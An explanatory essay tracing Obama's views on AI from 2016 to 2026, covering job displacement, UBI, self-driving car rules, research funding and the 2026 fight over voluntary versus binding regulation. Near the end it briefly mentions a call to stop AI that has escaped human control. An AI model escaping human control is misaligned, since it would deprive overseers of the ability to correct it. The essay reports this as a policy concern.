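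Unemployment among recent American graduates reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, according to Stanford researchers cited in Stenlund (2026), *Obama varnar för AI:s jobbslakt*. A weak hiring market unrelated to AI could account for some of that. But the December report considered these workers almost safe. It assumed that AI could not reproduce creativity or human judgment, and expected jobs that relied on them to thrive. Language models have greatly weakened that assumption. Obama's brief remark about repeatable high-skill jobs has held up better than the estimates his staff published two months later. His fear about low wages is harder to judge, because neither layoffs nor graduate unemployment measures what low-paid workers earn.

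The council had about 35 staff when Furman ran it. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimated that about ten people with AI could now do most of its work. He thought AI could do 95 percent of his own work as a junior staffer there in the Clinton years, but not the chair's job of briefing the president, testifying to Congress and sitting in meetings. Seniority is not the only factor, since junior staff at the National Economic Council, which spends more time on negotiation, are probably safer than some senior economists at his old council. This is the task-based view of automation, but the result is far less comforting than 9 percent, because 25 jobs could go without AI replacing anyone completely. It is one former chair's thought experiment, and he wrote that many friends and former colleagues reacted badly to an earlier version.

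It also shows a problem with training, the remedy he preferred to UBI in 2016. Training helps people get jobs that exist, but junior analysts learn much of their trade by doing work that AI can now do, such as writing memos, and a course cannot easily replace two years of that practice under a demanding boss.

The debate on UBI has lasted at least the ten years Obama predicted. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Andrew Yang, who made UBI the center of his 2020 presidential campaign, believed an AI "job apocalypse" was already under way, and that Elon Musk and Sam Altman shared his support for a universal income. Trials can show how people spend the money and whether they work less. But a trial that pays a small group for a few years cannot show what effects the taxes for a national program would have, or whether a broad base of people would accept such a program, which was one of Obama's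 two doubts.

### Obama at Colgate in September 2026

Obama returned to the subject on September 18, 2026, during Family Weekend at Colgate University in New York State. He had already urged young European leaders to work on job displacement and a few other AI issues, the Obama Foundation reported. At Colgate he focused on skilled work, using the example of law firms, which pay junior lawyers high salaries to do research, review documents and draft. According to Stenlund, he said that AI is expensive and that firms buy it because they can then do without those junior lawyers. He thought the economic effects might be larger than many people expected, according to InternetUA's *Компанії самі це не вирішать* (2026), which drew on Obama's own post about the event. He allowed that the commercial benefits of AI might be exaggerated, but not the technology itself.

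In 2016 Obama started with low-wage workers and added skilled jobs only after Ito spoke. At Colgate his main example was skilled jobs, and the threat to them was something firms were already buying. He also thought there was less time to adjust. He said that less than a year earlier, about 90 percent of what AI models learned had come from people, and that this share was now approaching half. Stenlund gives no source for these figures, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure them, but they explain why Obama expected change to speed up.

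His account of the law firm's motive is plausible but incomplete. A firm might buy AI to take on more clients with the same staff, and it could even hire if cheaper legal work brought in enough new business. About 41 percent of American workers were using AI by the end of 2025, according to Conference Board figures that Stenlund cites, and most of them evidently still had jobs. Neither Stenlund nor InternetUA mentions UBI in describing the event. A UBI of $1,000 a month would replace only a small part of a junior lawyer's high salary, and it would not replace the training needed to become a senior lawyer.

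## What did Obama want government to do about AI?

In an answer that Futurism reprinted, Obama said government's role should change as a new technology matures. Early on, government should use "a relatively light touch", spend heavily on research, and keep basic and applied researchers talking to each other. As the technology matures and becomes harder to fit into existing regulation, government "needs to be involved a little bit more". Obama wanted the rules to "reflect a broad base set of values", and did not want officials always to force new technology into old rules. He did not say how to tell when a technology has matured.

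Most people who answered the White House's request for comments that summer also favored a light touch, according to the National Science and Technology Council. They thought broad regulation of AI research or practice would be inadvisable at the time and preferred to adapt existing rules. The Council's October report gave much the same advice. If a regulator already covered a risk, officials should first ask whether its existing rules were good enough. They should also consider the risks that AI removes as well as those it adds. Under this approach, the highway safety agency would deal with self-driving cars and the Federal Aviation Administration with drones, so the country would not need a regulator for AI as such.

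### Rules for self-driving cars

Obama gave the example of a self-driving car that must choose between saving a pedestrian and saving its passenger. He thought the technology was "essentially here" and could drastically reduce traffic deaths, but that someone still had to decide what the car should do in that situation.

Carmakers are poorly placed to decide alone whether a car should protect its passenger or a pedestrian. The passenger is often the customer, so a company competing for buyers has a reason to favor the passenger. A public rule could give weight to both. It might be hard to enforce, though, because engineers may never write an instruction about whom to protect in a car that relies on machine learning. The car's behavior would depend on its training, so a regulator would have to test what the car does.

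The Council paid more attention to ordinary driving. A skilled driver will sometimes cross a double-yellow line to avoid an accident, so a car that obeys every traffic law is not necessarily the safest one. Such situations are rare, but American roads had only about one death for every 100 million miles driven, so a car that handles rare situations badly could easily have a higher death rate.

It also takes a long time to show that a car is safer than a human driver. Assuming that deaths occur at random, a fleet has to drive about 300 million miles without one before its maker can be 95 percent confident that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Near misses are much more common and would provide evidence sooner. Commercial airlines had a system for sharing such data, but carmakers did not. The Council recommended that the Department of Transportation work with carmakers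 on sharing it.

The Department of Transportation released its first policy on automated vehicles on September 20, 2016. It gave manufacturers a 15-point safety assessment as guidance, offered states a model policy, and explained how regulators could use their existing powers, for example by exempting unusual designs for testing. It also discussed new powers that regulators might seek later. This was close to the two stages Obama described, with light regulation early on and more government involvement as a technology matures.

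The same department took nearly the opposite approach to drones. In August 2016 the Federal Aviation Administration allowed widespread commercial flights of drones under 55 pounds for the first time, but only in daylight, at 400 feet or lower, within sight of a licensed operator and never over people. It planned to relax these limits as evidence of safety built up. Obama had instead described starting with light rules and tightening them later, which works best when early mistakes are small or easy to correct.

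### Who should pay for research?

Dadich asked where the center of AI research should be. In the part of his answer that MIT News quoted, Obama complained that society's "general commitment" to basic research had diminished, and that ideology and rhetoric had helped wear away confidence in collective action. Ito replied that most of the billion-dollar laboratories were now in the private sector.

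The Council expected private companies to be the main source of progress in AI, but not to pay for enough basic research. A firm that does such research bears the whole cost, while competitors, universities and the public share the benefit.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A project would cost a firm $10 million and produce benefits worth $30 million, of which the firm could capture $6 million. The firm would lose $4 million, so it turns the project down, and the country misses a net gain of $20 million. A public grant of $5 million would make the project profitable for the firm, which would then pay $5 million to earn $6 million.

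Delay adds to the problem. Researchers told the government that major advances in computer science had often taken 15 years or more to get from the laboratory to industrial maturity. If the $30 million in the example arrives after 15 years and the firm wants a return of 10 percent a year, the money is worth only about $7 million to the firm today. The firm would therefore reject the project even if it could keep the full $30 million. A government satisfied with 3 percent a year would value the same benefits at about $19 million and go ahead.

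The Council cited research suggesting that total spending on research and development was a quarter to a half of the best level for economic growth. The president's economists had also concluded that doubling or tripling research investment would benefit the country overall. Both estimates cover all fields, so they are weak evidence about how much to spend on AI. The federal government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research and development in 2015 and expected to spend about $1.2 billion in 2016. At that rate of growth, the budget would take about eight years to double. The Council wanted the government to prioritize basic and long-term AI research but did not propose a sum.

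The National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), released with the October report, directed federal money toward work that industry was unlikely to fund, on the assumption that industry's own investment would keep growing. The priorities included safety, the ethical and legal effects of AI, public datasets, and standards for testing. Many people can use a good safety test or a public dataset, but the organization that pays for it may earn little. The plan was more a list of priorities than a commitment to spend, since it left each agency to set its own research agenda within its own budget.

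Private spending has since grown much larger. In September 2026, Google said it would invest €13 billion in four data center sites in Finland, according to Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*. That is more than ten times what the federal government expected to spend on AI research in 2016. The two sums are not equivalent, because a data center is not basic research and much of its computing may go to serving customers. But a university laboratory that depends on federal grants cannot buy computing power on that scale.

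Private money for AI is plentiful, which weakens the general argument that the field is short of funds. The argument is stronger for research whose benefits a company cannot keep. Companies can keep more of the benefit by publishing less, as the Council feared they might, but then outsiders learn less. Safety research is also harder to fund privately, because many of the people it protects are not customers of the company that pays for it.

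### Obama's remarks in September 2026

Obama discussed private laboratories again on September 10, 2026, at a Democratic fundraiser in Manhattan. He said AI was "moving very fast in private hands" and could be dangerous "if we don't get on top of it", according to Reuters' *Obama voices caution on AI, urges Democrats to tackle it, NYT says* (2026), which cited the New York Times. He urged Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, to prepare a framework for "a very public conversation" about AI if the party won the House that November. He also wanted the 2028 presidential candidates to make AI a central issue and have a clear plan for it.

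The Associated Press' *While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026) also quoted Obama as saying that such a plan should address safety and the protection of children, and be concrete about where jobs would be lost and how the government would respond. He described what the plan should cover but left most of the policy to others.

According to the Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *"안전" vs "중국 경쟁"⋯AI 속도 놓고 엇갈린 오바마·트럼프*, Obama was not asking for slower development and still thought that well-managed AI could benefit society. Jeffries did favor slowing down, as did Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who on September 12 urged AI companies to hold back work on making their models more capable. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with Amodei, so for a few days the heads of some of the largest AI companies were asking for more restraint than Obama was.

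On September 14 Obama released a statement supporting federal regulation. "Voluntary standards made by a handful of tech companies won't be enough," he said, according to Free Press Journal's *Obama Backs AI Safety Laws, Warns Of ‘Potential Catastrophe’ Without Regulation*. He accepted that "we can't stuff AI back in a box", but thought people could still decide together how to develop and use it.

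### Trump's response

President Donald Trump had taken a different view the day before, while visiting Ireland. He conceded that "we can put guardrails" but didn't describe any, and he blamed the warnings on "negative forces" that he didn't identify. The Associated Press quoted him as saying that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins".

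On September 14 Trump went further on his social network, Truth Social, calling the fear of AI "destroying Humanity" a hoax. Stan reported that Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed him. Trump named Amodei, but his criticism applies equally to Obama's warning of a potential catastrophe. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

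Executives may have a reasonable motive for requesting regulation, similar to the argument about basic research. A company that slows down alone loses customers, while everyone shares the added safety. A rule that also binds its competitors would remove most of that disadvantage. Large companies may also like rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Either motive could explain the requests, but neither shows whether the danger is real.

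The objection about China is more serious. Johnson argued that the United States would lose to China if it regulated AI in a hurry. David Sacks, who chairs the White House's council of science advisers, reportedly doubted that China would join an international agreement to slow down. Sacks's point counts against Amodei's proposal more than Obama's, since Obama had not asked for a slowdown. Johnson's argument applies to both, but its strength depends on the rule. A week of safety tests before a release would reduce a company's lead only slightly, whereas a license that took a year to obtain could erase most of it.

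### Did Obama change his mind?

Obama's position in 2026 mostly applies the second stage of his 2016 answer, in which he expected government to do more as the technology matured. He had wanted regulation to rest on widely shared values, not only those of the people building AI, and his call for a public conversation follows from that. He had also worried in 2016 that Americans were losing confidence in collective action, which he was now asking them to take.

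But "a little bit more" involvement in existing regulatory structures understates what he came to support. In 2016 the government was adapting the rules for particular products, such as cars and drones. A language model can write code, answer medical questions or help someone break into a computer, so it does not fall under any one regulator. Federal safety rules for AI itself are closer to the broad regulation that commenters advised against in 2016.

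Obama's reason for acting had changed too. In 2016 he thought government should hold back while a technology was young and still changing, and get more involved as it matured. In 2026 AI was still changing quickly, and he gave that speed as a reason to regulate it. The two positions are compatible if "mature" means powerful and widely used, but not if it means settled. He never defined the word, so almost any later call for regulation would fit what he told Wired.

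### The voluntary accord and calls for binding rules

The Trump administration has relied on voluntary commitments. It already had an optional system for developers to give the government access to advanced models for security assessments, Free Press Journal noted. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of the main AI companies agreed to a voluntary accord on standards. "They're going to be policing each other," Trump told reporters, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026).

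Two weeks earlier, Obama had said that voluntary standards would not be enough. The government has little power over a company that breaks a voluntary agreement, although rival companies may at least notice the breach.

Reuters reported that growing numbers of lawmakers were calling for tougher rules that September. House Democrats planned to discuss AI at a meeting on September 15, and Pete Buttigieg, a former transportation secretary, wanted a way to stop AI that had escaped human control, according to 정. But Speaker Johnson, who has considerable control over which bills the House votes on, opposed regulating AI in a hurry.
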